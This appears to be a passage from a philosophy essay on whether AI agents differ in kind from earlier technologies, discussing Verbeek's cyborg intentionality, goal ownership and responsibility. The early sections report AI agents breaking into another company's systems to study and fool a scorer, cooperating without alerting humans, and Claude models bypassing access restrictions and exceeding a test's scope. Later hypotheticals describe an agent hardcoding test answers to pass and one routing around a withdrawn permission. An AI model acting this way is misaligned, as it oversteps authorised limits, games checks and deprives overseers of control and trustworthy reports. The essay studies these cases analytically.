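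These figures are rough because AI agents did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Motive here means the reason an agent gave in its written reasoning, which may not match what went on inside the model. Still, the agents' behaviour fits the reasons they gave, since they had already spent days on joint projects to fool the scorer before the attack.

This is very good evidence for unrequested instrumental goals. No one asked the agents to study the scorer, let alone to enter another company's systems to look for clues about it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and a few held back. One agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. But such reservations rarely made much difference. METR had the records searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and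 six, none of which went through with it.

Helping one another is a better candidate for a final goal that nobody gave the agents. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the rest useful information. One agent reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". METR calls this peer altruism. These agents may have wanted to help others for its own sake, but their behaviour could also mean that they wanted tasks to pass and did not much care whose.

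Behaviour alone may never settle such questions. MacDermott and colleagues proved that when a system can affect its final goal only through an intermediate thing, it will seem to pursue the intermediate thing at least as much as the goal. Researchers would have to cut the link between the two to tell which one the system is pursuing, as with the mouse on the ice. For example, they could put the agents in a setting where helping others doesn't affect anyone's score, and see if they still help.

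Hipólito's point about hidden people also applies to the July break-in. OpenAI's staff chose a model that the company described as highly persistent, gave it some impossible tasks, and let thousands of copies share a software store that was not built to keep users apart. Those decisions explain much of why the break-in was possible, but no human decided to attack Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses smaller cases involving the company's Claude models and sorts them into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact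 to be minimal.

In most of these actions, Claude seems to have chosen means that a sensible user would have forbidden. Someone wanted data, and Claude went around a barrier to get it. Getting past the barrier was at most a short-lived instrumental goal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports a stranger case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, with the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It is hard to think of a goal this would serve. Most likely the model filled in the form because it was there, in which case the tip would be poor evidence that the model had goals in any sense beyond choosing a step badly.

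An AI agent took more serious actions in a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three earlier incidents partly to the company's own security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". Because a narrow task is a goal set by someone else, the incidents, on Anthropic's diagnosis, are evidence of how far an agent will go in choosing means and forming instrumental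 goals, but little evidence about whether agents have final goals that nobody gave them.

It is hard to say how often such things happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four break-ins to outside systems, including one that an earlier, smaller search had missed, and no other incidents as serious. In all four, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected the model to the real internet. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than the July attack, in which the agents knew they were dealing with another company.

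The closest thing to a final goal that nobody gave the AI comes from case studies on Anthropic's alignment research blog. In them, a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Protecting another model is not an obvious step toward anything a user asked for, but the goal may still have come from training.

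### Whether a derived goal can be an agent's own

The July agents' interest in their scores was probably also a derived goal. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automated tests, and a model rewarded this way many times could easily come to pursue passing for its own sake. If so, the goal came from training, although no engineer wanted it in that form.

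If a derived goal can never be an agent's own, then these agents had no goals of their own, and very few people have any either. People owe their hunger and taste for sugar to evolution, and their language, manners and often their religion and career to the adults who raised them.

A goal can be an agent's own even if someone else planned for the agent to have it. A woman whose parents steered her toward medicine from the age of five can still want to cure her patients, and it would be odd to tell her that this is really her parents' goal. So although people plan an AI's goals and evolution didn't plan ours, that difference doesn't show that the AI's goals aren't its own. It also doesn't apply to the July agents, since nobody planned for them to be interested in the scorer.

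A more useful question is whether the agent keeps pursuing a goal after the person who gave it withdraws it. If the doctor's parents change their minds and tell her to become a lawyer, she goes on treating patients. If the owner of the broken website tells her agent that she has decided to close the site, an agent that works as intended drops the repair. Its behaviour depends on what she wants, so the goal is still hers, whereas the doctor's goal is no longer her parents'. This is the causal test again, but here we vary the wishes of the person who gave the goal. The geneticist Preston Estep's claim that AI models only carry their users' goals describes this agent well.

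It describes the July agents much less well. One noted that the user had authorised only the target software, and others wrote similar things before carrying on. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one of them concluded. Their behaviour depended on what might raise a score, and what they knew of the user's wishes seldom changed it. To that extent the goal was theirs, wherever it came from. But no human told these agents to stop, and an agent that disregards what its user would probably want might still obey a direct order.

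Some philosophers would require more than persistence for a goal to be an agent's own. Harry Frankfurt argued that a desire is fully a person's own only if she endorses it on reflection, which is why an addict can feel that his craving is working against him. Derived goals can meet this standard, since people can endorse desires they got from their upbringing. It is unclear whether an AI agent can endorse anything. The July agents weighed reasons in writing, but weighing reasons for an action doesn't amount to endorsing the goal it serves.

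Barandiaran and Almendros would instead base ownership of a goal on having something to lose, as living things do. An animal that fails to find food dies, while an agent that fails its test only stops running, and some of the July agents readily gave up their runs. This difference may well determine whether anyone should pity an agent or blame it. It did little to help the staff at Hugging Face, who faced an attack by agents pursuing a goal that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI wanted them to have. Whether such goals make agents different in kind from older machines, or only more troublesome, depends on what else the older machines could do without their users.

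## The objection that agents differ in kind from earlier technologies

Older machines could do quite a lot without their users. A mousetrap works best in an empty kitchen, and a burglar alarm is for the hours when the family is out. So the discontinuity objection can't rest only on the fact that AI agents work unattended. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A mediating technology is directed at something only within a person's use of it.
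2. An AI agent keeps working toward an objective when nobody is perceiving or acting through it.
3. It adjusts to obstacles, which can include its user's attempts to redirect or stop it.
4. So a person and an agent can be in conflict, as a person and her spectacles cannot.
5. So agents differ in kind from mediating technologies, and what philosophers learned from spectacles may not apply to them.

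Step 1 fits the technologies behind the cyborg argument. Spectacles in a drawer aren't directed at anything. An outdoor thermometer keeps responding to the cold when nobody is home, but its reading is about the weather only for someone who reads it. A mousetrap is a harder case, because it catches mice whether or not anyone is thinking about it. A defender of step 1 could answer that all its directedness came from the person who baited it. That is plausible, because the trap adds nothing to her plan and stays where she put it even if the mice start using a different hole.

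The objection therefore depends mostly on step 3. In the sense the objection needs, two parties are in conflict when each changes what it does to counter the other. A car with failed brakes may kill its driver, but it isn't in conflict with her, because if she steers it into a hedge to slow down, it won't change course to avoid the hedge. Conflict doesn't require ill will, and the agent need not even register that a person is opposing it.

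Suppose the owner of the broken website wakes, sees that her agent is about to delete an old database, and withdraws its permission to do so. The agent gets an error message that looks just like one from an ordinary fault. It has spent all night getting past faults, so it looks for another way to delete the database. An agent that works as intended would stop and ask her. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude has gone around access restrictions, which suggests that agents don't always stop, although an agent defying a direct order would be stronger evidence.

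The objection doesn't require agents to have minds. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a lecture in which the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "a radically new kind of agency", able to solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding or intention. If he is right, proving that an agent understands nothing is not enough to answer the objection.

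The objection also differs from the complaint that AI makes people passive, because a technology can replace people's work without acting against them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) borrows the social critic Ivan Illich's idea of "convivial" tools, which users control and which add to their autonomy. It recommends AI that people use to solve specific problems over agents that decide on their behalf, because the choice determines whether AI "extends human agency or replaces it". Replacement of this kind doesn't require conflict. Washing machines replaced hours of scrubbing, and a perfectly obedient agent could replace most of a person's work.

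### Three tests for a difference in kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler wrote at length about whether humans differ in kind from other animals. In *Intellect*, a reprint of an older text, Adler (2020) says that two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. A triangle differs in kind from a circle because it has angles, whereas two runways of different lengths differ only in degree. By this definition, almost any two things differ in kind. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a response to Adler's earlier book on the subject, points out that a man with two arms would differ in kind from a man with one.

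The objection therefore has to say which properties matter. Three tests can help:

- **Causal role.** Does the technology bring things about in a way that no earlier technology did?
- **Concepts.** Do people need new concepts to describe it and predict what it will do?
- **Rules of conduct.** Do the existing rules leave people unsure how they should use it?

The second and third tests come from the philosopher James Moor. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) argued that computers often create a "policy vacuum", in which nobody has settled how to use them, and that a "conceptual vacuum" often comes with it. For example, before deciding how to protect computer programs, people had to decide if a program was more like a text, which copyright covers, or a process, which a patent covers. The theft of an office computer creates neither vacuum, because everyone knows what theft is. Moor also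 recognized that people call things revolutionary too readily, and remarked that the maker of a dripless pouring spout might do so.

The table compares each technology with what people had before it. The last column adds the question on which the objection depends.

| Technology | New causal role? | New concepts? | New rules? | Can it counter its user's moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Hardly: they mostly restore ordinary sight | Few, outside optics | Few, such as wearing them to drive | No |
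| Writing | Yes: words have effects far away and after the writer's death | Yes, such as author and forgery | Yes, on signatures, wills and copyright | No |
| Smartphone with an engagement-driven feed | Yes: it selects what each user sees, based on her past behaviour | Some, such as engagement as opposed to preference | Yes, and people still dispute many of them | Yes, within a narrow range |
| Unattended AI agent | Yes: it chooses and takes long series of actions that nobody reviews | Yes, though people borrow many from law and employment | Yes, and few are settled | Yes, by many means |

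Writing passes all three tests, which is a problem for the objection. A rich man's will can keep money from his children for decades after his death, against their wishes. Few inventions have changed human affairs more than writing. Yet if the children find a loophole, the will doesn't change in response, and someone has to go to court. A technology can therefore differ in kind from everything before it without ever being in conflict with anyone. A defender of the continuity thesis could accept that agents pass all three tests and say that they are a new technology in the way writing once was. To rule this out, the objector has to identify a specific new causal role, that of countering what people do.

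The third test also supports the objection less than it seems to. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List discusses "responsibility gaps", which arise when an AI system does harm for which a person would have been to blame, but nobody involved is fully responsible. Its designers, owner and regulators may all have been careful. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers the liability. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will act as a moral agent, but transferring liability resembles car insurance, so a familiar kind of rule could fill part of this new gap.

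### The feed that serves someone else

The hardest case for the objection is the smartphone feed, because it already serves an objective that isn't its user's. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) treat a recommender system as a software agent that acts to maximise some quantity its developer cares about, such as revenue, and whose success depends partly on what the user does. The system in effect collaborates with the user when the choices that raise revenue are also good for her, and competes with her when they are bad for her. They list coercion, deception and persuasion as the ways a competing system can get her to act.

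There is some evidence of competition. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

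Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans in their late teens and early twenties who often engaged with low-quality posts despite saying they wanted high-quality information. When participants put together a feed for an imaginary person, it was higher in quality, and more satisfying to them, than a feed built to maximise engagement. The study can't show how common the problem is, because it excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences.

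The participants blamed the ranking, but part of the conflict is inside the user, who wants both to read about the election and to watch strangers shout at each other. The company makes more money from the second desire, and its system responds to that desire.

A defender of the continuity thesis can use the feed to pose a dilemma. If the feed differs in kind from spectacles, then the break came before agents. If it doesn't, then a technology can serve someone else's objective, adapt to its user and work against her without differing in kind from earlier mediating technologies.

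An objector might reply that the feed acts only through its user. It earns the company nothing unless she looks at it and scrolls, so she can stop it by leaving her phone in another room. This is mostly right, although notifications may draw her back.

A more promising difference between agents and earlier technologies is the range of means they can use. A recommender system mainly selects what comes next. If a user limits herself to thirty minutes a day on the app, the system can make those minutes more absorbing, but it can't remove the limit, as an agent with access to her phone's settings could. If the app does get around the limit, the company's engineers probably redesigned something.

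On this reply, the feed falls partway between earlier technologies and agents, and the objector has to give up the claim that nothing before AI agents could work against its user. The reply does more damage to the continuity thesis, whose fifth step relies on the unstated premise that a technology which helps to form us can't also have ends of its own. The feed challenges that premise, which seemed safe when the examples were flints and books, because it shapes what many young people pay attention to while serving an end they don't share. A defender can still say that the end belongs to the company and not to the software, but that distinction makes little difference to the user.

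### Dogs, servants and companies

People have always perceived and acted through other beings as well as through tools. The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty described a blind man who no longer notices his cane and feels the ground at its tip. If the man gets a guide dog, he finds his way through it much as he did through the cane. But the dog can see a car that he can't, and its trainers have taught it to refuse a command that would take him into the road. It is also interested in things nobody trained it to care about, such as cats, so it and the man can want to go in different directions.

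In *More than a tool*, a philosophical history of technology, Miroslav Vacura (2025) compares neural-network AI to dogs. He takes the comparison from the philosopher John Sullins, who counts domesticated dogs as technology if the word means manipulating nature to achieve human goals. People train both dogs and neural networks for their own purposes, and neither is wholly predictable. Horses fit the comparison too, since riders have relied on them for thousands of years even though some still bolt.

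Human servants had goals of their own in the fullest sense. Wealthy households saw, heard and acted through servants who wrote their letters, tasted their food and carried their messages. Aristotle called a slave a living tool. The description was false and cruel, and it didn't stop enslaved people from running away and rebelling. Calling an AI agent a tool is just as little help in predicting what it will do.

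Companies come closest to AI agents, because they are neither human nor animal and people set them up for a purpose. List argues that a company can be a goal-directed agent in its own right. Economists explain what companies do by assuming that companies pursue profit, and they can't explain it nearly as well without that assumption. This gives us a provisional reason to think that companies really have goals, just as the success of physics gives us a reason to believe in gravity.

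One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List also suggests that companies and states are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

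If List is right, people were living with artificial agents long before anyone built a computer. But he also points out that people make up a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist. A company can't act unless some of its members act, so even a ruthless plan has to pass through people who might refuse, resign or call a journalist. A group of AI agents doing the same work may include no such people. He concludes that, with the more autonomous AI systems, artefacts have become genuine decision-makers, "perhaps for the first time in human history".

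So agents are new as technology, but people have long dealt with other parties that had ends of their own. A defender of the continuity thesis could reasonably argue that AI agents continue the old human habit of living with animals, servants and institutions. That history is much less reassuring than the history of spectacles, because people needed bridles to rely on horses, and contracts, auditors and courts to rely on companies. Those arrangements took centuries to work out, even though the abilities of horses and clerks hardly changed from one generation to the next.

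Teachers, like parents, shape people without sharing all their goals. After ten years with a strict piano teacher, a girl winces at wrong notes as he did, but she wants to join a band rather than enter the competitions he has in mind for her. She may even use the musical judgement he taught her to argue with him.

List compares the designers of an AI system to parents, who aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do. People influence AI models through the writing used to train them, and the models now influence how people write. Neither influence guarantees that people and models have the same goals.

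### Where the break might come

Vacura divides the history of technology into five stages, according to how each technology mediates between people and the world:

1. Extensions of the limbs, such as a hammer or a dentist's probe.
2. Simple mechanisms that redirect force, such as a lever or a pulley.
3. Machines with their own source of power, such as a steam engine or a crane.
4. Machines with a built-in control system, such as an industrial robot.
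5. Systems based on large neural networks.

Vacura adds a hypothetical sixth stage for conscious machines. A crane still works almost like a limb, and an experienced operator attends to the load and hardly notices the levers. An industrial robot can work unattended for long periods, but he still puts the important break after it, because engineers planned its every movement in advance. If it does something odd, they can stop it, trace the fault to a particular instruction and trust it again after fixing it. A neural network learns its rules from data and stores them across up to trillions of connections. Nobody can fully reconstruct why it produced a given output, and its users can only estimate how likely it is to behave well.

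This break is real, but it comes at a different point from the one the objection describes. Opacity makes conflict harder to foresee, but conflict can occur without it. A chess program with hand-written rules, which belongs to the fourth stage, can counter its opponent's moves well enough to beat the person who wrote it. A neural network that sorts holiday photographs is opaque, but it acts only when given a photograph and obstructs no one.

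Vacura also gives two accounts of what has changed. He describes all five stages as mediating technologies, which would support the continuity thesis, but elsewhere writes that fifth-stage systems no longer mediate between people and the world, which would support the objection. Perhaps both are true of different uses. He allows that a neural network can still extend a person's abilities when it predicts what she means to do and corrects her movements to match.

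*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical paper from BI Norwegian Business School in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the break at agents. It calls agentic AI "a reconstitution of agency itself", on the grounds that agents can revise their own goals. Its name for this ability is "synthetic teleology", from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. The central equation is:

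G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ(t), E(t))

Here G(t) is the system's goal at time *t*, S(t) is its picture of its surroundings, and Δ(t) is the gap between the goal and what the system finds. E(t) stands for constraints, such as deadlines and safety rules. The function *f* produces a new goal, whereas an ordinary control system keeps its goal fixed and changes only its actions.

The paper's example is an agent whose goal is to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the databases, finds very little on finance, and changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI in general, with a subsection on finance. According to the paper, this revision of the objective separates synthetic teleology from classical optimisation.

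The example doesn't support such a large claim. Whoever asked for the survey presumably wanted something worth reading by the deadline, and the agent changed the topic to provide it. A research assistant who did the same would be using her initiative within the job. The equation also fits a thermostat that lowers its target from 20 degrees to 16 when the house is empty, because the new goal depends on the old goal and the surroundings. Nobody would call this a reconstitution of agency. An agent that revised its goal in a way its user had ruled out, and then kept the new goal when she objected, would be much stronger evidence.

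*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* proposes ways to measure such things, including how well a goal survives a disturbance, but acknowledges that they have not yet been tested on a large scale in real organisations. It describes the latest systems as "not a discrete technological leap" but a convergence of older lines of work, yet elsewhere calls them a decisive break from classical artefacts. Both descriptions can be true only if a series of small changes can add up to a break.

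### Degrees and thresholds

Gradualists think agents differ from earlier technologies only by a series of small changes. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) introduces "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the features people associate with agents, such as acting on its environment, pursuing goals, adapting and working autonomously. It traces the idea of a spectrum to 1995, when the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one.

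The features the objection relies on all seem to come in degrees. A mousetrap takes one step by itself. A washing machine works through a fixed programme for an hour, a robot vacuum cleaner steers around chairs for an afternoon, and an AI agent may spend all night trying one repair after another. It would be hard to say which of these is the first that is no longer a tool.

A continuous scale can include a sharp change. Water molecules move faster as ice warms, and at zero degrees the ice melts. Adler calls the difference between ice and water a superficial difference in kind, because an underlying difference in degree explains it. His earlier definition, which Economos quotes, uses the phrase "critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". A radical difference in kind would have no underlying difference in degree to explain it.

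Agents differ from older software only superficially in Adler's sense, since they run on chips that do the same sort of arithmetic as a spellchecker, in far greater amounts. The term is unfortunate, because a superficial difference can still matter in practice, as the difference between ice and water matters to someone walking across a frozen lake.

Many scales, such as children's height, have no such threshold, so the objector has to say where the threshold for agents is and why it matters. One possibility follows from the definition of conflict. Suppose a woman is trying to keep an agent away from some files and can't switch it off. Four routes to the files are open when she starts, and she can close six an hour. If the agent finds five new routes an hour, the number of open routes falls by one an hour, and she has closed them all after four hours. If it finds seven an hour, the number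 rises by one an hour and she never catches up.

The step from five to seven is a difference in degree, but it determines whether she can stop the agent. Nobody has measured such rates for real agents, and real contests would be messier. Still, the example shows that the threshold depends on the person as well as the machine, because she closes no routes while she sleeps and even a slow agent can then get ahead of her.

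List draws his line partly according to a system's surroundings. He thinks a driverless car on an open road raises a new kind of risk, but an automated train in a tunnel does not. He says AI systems above "a certain threshold of autonomy" are new agents, but doesn't say exactly where that threshold is. By his reasoning, an AI agent could be little more than an advanced tool in a sealed test environment and something else once it has internet access.

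Economos suspected that differences in kind depend on the model used to describe things. Physicists don't define temperature for a single molecule, so "a molecule has no temperature" may reflect their concepts more than the molecule itself. Similarly, an engineer who counts operations on a chip will find no threshold between a spellchecker and an agent, but someone trying to keep an agent out of her files may quickly find one.

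The difference therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison, but it is still real. A historian of literacy can reasonably go on grouping chatbots with printing presses. For someone who wants to know whether she can correct an agent once it has started, the horse and the company are better comparisons than spectacles. All of this assumes that she and the agent are separate parties, which many postphenomenologists would dispute because they think people and their technologies always share agency.

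## Verbeek's cyborg intentionality and agents that pull the other way

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, worked out in detail how people and devices might share agency. He started from intentionality, the way perception and thought are directed at something, which philosophers had long attributed only to humans. In *Cyborg intentionality*, Verbeek (2008) extended it to technologies, and to people and technologies combined, and distinguished three kinds.

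**Mediated intentionality** is a person's directedness toward something through a device, as when someone looks through glasses, reads a thermometer or talks on the telephone. The person still does the seeing or listening, but couldn't have the experience without the device.

**Hybrid intentionality** belongs to a person whose body has merged with a technology. Verbeek's examples include pacemakers, artificial heart valves, antidepressants and microchips implanted to improve poor sight. He marks the merger with a slash:

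(human / technology) → world

Verbeek thinks we can still distinguish what a person wearing glasses contributes to the experience from what the lenses contribute. We can't do this with an implant or a drug, so he counts the result as a new experiencing being. FutureLearn's course text even says that the user and the implant "are one".

**Composite intentionality** arises when a device has a directedness of its own and a person attends to the result. Verbeek takes one example, the sound recorder, from Ihde. At a noisy dinner a woman follows what her brother is saying and hardly hears the cutlery. When she plays back a recording, the cutlery is surprisingly loud, because the recorder doesn't favour the sounds that matter to her. Verbeek therefore replaces the dash in Ihde's hermeneutic relation with an arrow:

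human → (technology → world)

The recorder is directed at the sounds in the room, and the woman is directed at the recording.

Some composites show people things they could never see for themselves. The Dutch artist Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight, with exposures of several hours. Passing animals and ripples on a lake leave no trace, so only lasting things appear. Another of Verbeek's examples is De Realisten, who take stereo photographs of objects that have the same shape but are made of different materials, such as wood and bronze. A viewer with 3D equipment sees a solid-looking blend of the two that couldn't exist. Verbeek says that Hooijmans's camera expands human vision, while the stereo camera constructs a new reality.

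Long before today's AI agents, Verbeek argued that technologies can have an intentionality of their own, so he didn't treat every device as a passive lens. But he developed the composite relation from the hermeneutic relation, in which a person reads a device. He left the alterity relation unchanged because he was mainly interested in relations that connect people to the world through technology. An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, since its user talks to it and also relies on it to change things in the world.

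### Picking out the world and pursuing an objective

Verbeek uses "directedness" to mean the specific way a technology picks out certain aspects of reality. A thermometer is directed at temperature but does nothing to warm a cold room, while a thermostat is directed at temperature and also works to bring the room to 20 degrees.

The agent that repairs a website overnight also has both directedness in Verbeek's sense and an objective. It encounters the site as log entries, error codes and test results, whereas a customer encounters a page that won't load. This directedness doesn't determine the agent's objective, because another agent could read the same logs in order to bring the site down.

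Directedness still affects what an agent ends up pursuing, because the agent can guide its actions only by what it detects. If an agent's only evidence that the site works is test results, it will behave the same whether it aims at a working site or at passing the tests, as long as the tests are reliable.

Roberto Redaelli, a philosopher who has applied Verbeek's ideas to AI in several papers, reports in *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Verbeek later separated directedness from the ability to form intentions. Verbeek thought the ability depends on directedness, since people must interpret the world before they can intend to act in it. He also used "intentionality" for the way technologies direct what people do. Obstetric ultrasound, for example, has no objective, but it turns an unborn child into a possible patient and presents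 parents with decisions that earlier parents never had to make.

Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn objected that technologies have no intentions to act, and that their influence is not active in the sense of being independent of their designers. Redaelli replies that Verbeek never claimed otherwise, and that the critics overlooked the "co-" in Verbeek's statement that technologies "co-shape" human life.

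This is a good defence of what Verbeek wrote about ultrasound, but it leaves only two options for AI agents. They can have the directedness that even a thermometer has, or a conscious intention to act, which Redaelli thinks machines lack. An objective that a system pursues without being conscious fits neither option, and chess programs have had such objectives for decades.

John Sullins, the philosopher who counts domesticated dogs as technology, takes a middle position. He would attribute intentions to a robot if its behaviour were so complex that people had to rely on everyday ideas about intending good or harm to explain it. Redaelli (2024), in *Dall'intenzionalità alla preterintenzionalità*, objects that these ideas apply to conscious beings. But people don't need them to find out whether a system pursues an objective. They can change what its actions lead to and observe whether it adapts.

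### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a baker wants a program that works out delivery charges from the weight of a cake and the distance to the customer. She gives an AI agent twenty past orders with the correct charges, to use as tests. The agent finds a formula that gets seventeen of them right. The other three went to old friends, who got a discount that the baker forgot to mention. After several more attempts, the agent replaces the formula with a list of the twenty orders and their charges. The program now passes every test, but it charges nothing for any order that isn't on the list.

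If the baker and the agent form a composite, it is hard to say what the composite is directed at. It could be directed at a program that works, which would mean the agent simply made a mistake. But the agent's behaviour followed the tests, not the customers. Had the baker left out the three discounted orders, the agent would have kept its formula, which would have served new customers well. The composite could instead be directed at passing the tests, but then it no longer includes the baker's wish, even though she started the process.

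We wanted to understand what happens when the agent can't find a program that both works and passes. Saying that it is directed at both doesn't help us predict that, although the baker would certainly like a program that does both.

Verbeek's scheme describes the baker's side well. She reads "20 of 20 passed" much as she would read a thermometer, and takes it to be about her deliveries. Like someone with a broken thermometer, she is misled because she relies on how a device picks out the world. But the agent kept changing the program until the result was the one she had asked for, whereas a thermometer doesn't break in whatever way will produce the reading its owner hopes for. The scheme can't show this because it still lacks an arrow from the technology to the human, which Ritter found missing from the school's diagrams.

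### Whether adding assumes cooperation

Verbeek says that composite intentionality results from "adding" a technology's directedness to a person's, and that the two work "in cooperation". But addition alone doesn't require cooperation. If one tug pulls a barge north with a force of three tonnes and another pulls it east with a force of four, the combined force is five tonnes, about 53 degrees east of north, even if the crews agree on nothing. We can use the sum to predict where the barge will be pulled, but neither crew is trying to go that way, so that direction isn't an aim they share. If each crew also changes its pull in response to the other, we can't work out the sum without knowing how they respond.

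In Verbeek's examples, the person and the device differ but don't oppose each other. The recorder picks up the clatter of cutlery that the woman would rather not hear, but if she moves the microphone closer to her brother, the recorder does nothing to restore the noise. Hooijmans wants his camera to leave out passing animals.

Opponents can form a useful composite if someone arranges the contest well. Redaelli mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Each can gain only at the other's expense, but the images improve as both networks get better. A court similarly sets a prosecutor against a defence lawyer in the hope of reaching a fair verdict.

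The baker could arrange something similar by keeping ten orders back and testing the finished program on them. A program that only listed the first twenty orders would then fail, so the agent would do better to look for the rule behind the charges. This suggests a modest version of Verbeek's idea, in which people have to bring composition about, and it lasts only while the arrangement keeps the agent's objective in line with theirs. I think that is the version worth keeping, but it means giving up the claim that a person and her technology share agency whenever she uses it.

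### Results beyond anyone's intention

Redaelli's example of composite intentionality is Midjourney, a program that makes images from a short typed description. The user watches the images take shape and can then ask for changes. The user couldn't have predicted the result, and the program wouldn't have produced it without her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo introduced the word "midtended" for this kind of hybrid process. Both ideas fit a user who sees each draft and can reject it, whereas the baker saw only a test report.

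Redaelli admits that some questions from Verbeek's critics still lack full answers. One is how human intentionality can combine with machine intentionality that already incorporates human intentions. Redaelli also worries that the word "intentionality" makes people think machines mean to do things, so he proposes replacing it with "preter-intentionality", from the Latin *praeter*, "beyond". The term comes from law. In Italy, a man who means only to beat someone up but kills him may be guilty of *omicidio preterintenzionale*, because his intentional act caused a death that went beyond what he intended.

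Redaelli (2025) argues in *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence* that generative AI goes beyond human intentions in a similar way. Its results depend on what developers and users intended but can't be reduced to those intentions, and the machine has no conscious intention of its own. Redaelli adds that developers who want original images deliberately build systems whose output they can't foresee, so the results are more than unintended consequences.

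Here he disagrees with Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who regards computer systems as extensions of human agency. Johnson argues that a system that learns still learns the way people programmed it to, so designers and users who can't foresee what it will do are taking a risk. That reasonably describes what the baker did, but it is less convincing for an artist who uses Midjourney because she wants to be surprised.

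Preter-intentionality improves on composite intentionality in one respect, because it doesn't assume that the person and the machine cooperate. But the comparison with Italian law shows that it leaves out the agent's pursuit of a goal. Nobody was aiming at the victim's death, whereas the agent revised its program repeatedly until the tests passed. "Beyond the user's intention" applies equally to a beautiful picture, a random bug and a workaround that an agent spent an hour looking for. Only the workaround would have changed if the tests had been different, and the baker needs to know this to prevent another one.

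Redaelli's work on responsibility holds up better. His "composite responsibility" includes everyone involved in making and using an AI system and takes into account how the technology shaped their choices, but it does not hold the machine responsible. He argues that a tool's causal role is easy to separate from its users' moral role when rescuers pull a child out of a well with a rope, but much harder to separate when a machine changes its behaviour in unforeseen situations. He adds that investigators have to trace interactions between machines back to the people who programmed, produced and used them.

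The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 interacted in just this way. People can be responsible for such an attack even if they did not share the agents' aim.

### Whether there is a purely human part

Redaelli's question about what goes into a composite also applies to its human part. Pavanini argues that hybrid intentionality presupposes something purely human that technology affected only later. He points to Verbeek's remark that intentionality used to belong "to the realm of the exclusively human". If technology has always shaped people, Pavanini says, it makes no sense to claim that pacemakers and antidepressants have only now reached a part of them that technology hadn't touched.

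The remark is about a concept, so Verbeek may have meant only that philosophers used to apply the concept to humans alone. Early in the article, he cites Stiegler's view that humans have, in a sense, always been cyborgs. But he also writes that technology "has started to interfere explicitly with the nature of human beings", which is hard to reconcile with Stiegler. Pavanini's charge is therefore fair to only part of what Verbeek wrote.

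Pavanini has two further objections. The first is that postphenomenologists study technology from the user's point of view, which requires them to keep the person and the device distinct. Ihde excluded medical drugs from his analysis for this reason. The second objection is historical. Pavanini asks how a modern antidepressant differs from a traditional herbal infusion, or an implant from dentures or a tattoo, if the criterion is that the technology physically alters the person.

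Verbeek could answer that what matters is whether people can tell the two contributions apart in experience. But it is uncertain whether people with implants can do so. Cochlear implants, for example, enable some deaf people to hear. *Embodying a translation technology*, a study of these implants, finds that the wearer's relation to the world "defies easy categorization" in Ihde and Verbeek's terms.

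Pavanini directs his criticism at hybrid intentionality, but it is also a problem for composite intentionality. The baker's idea of a fair delivery charge already depends on scales, maps and money. If her intentionality involves technology, and the agent's involves human intentions, we can't treat one as purely human and the other as purely technological.

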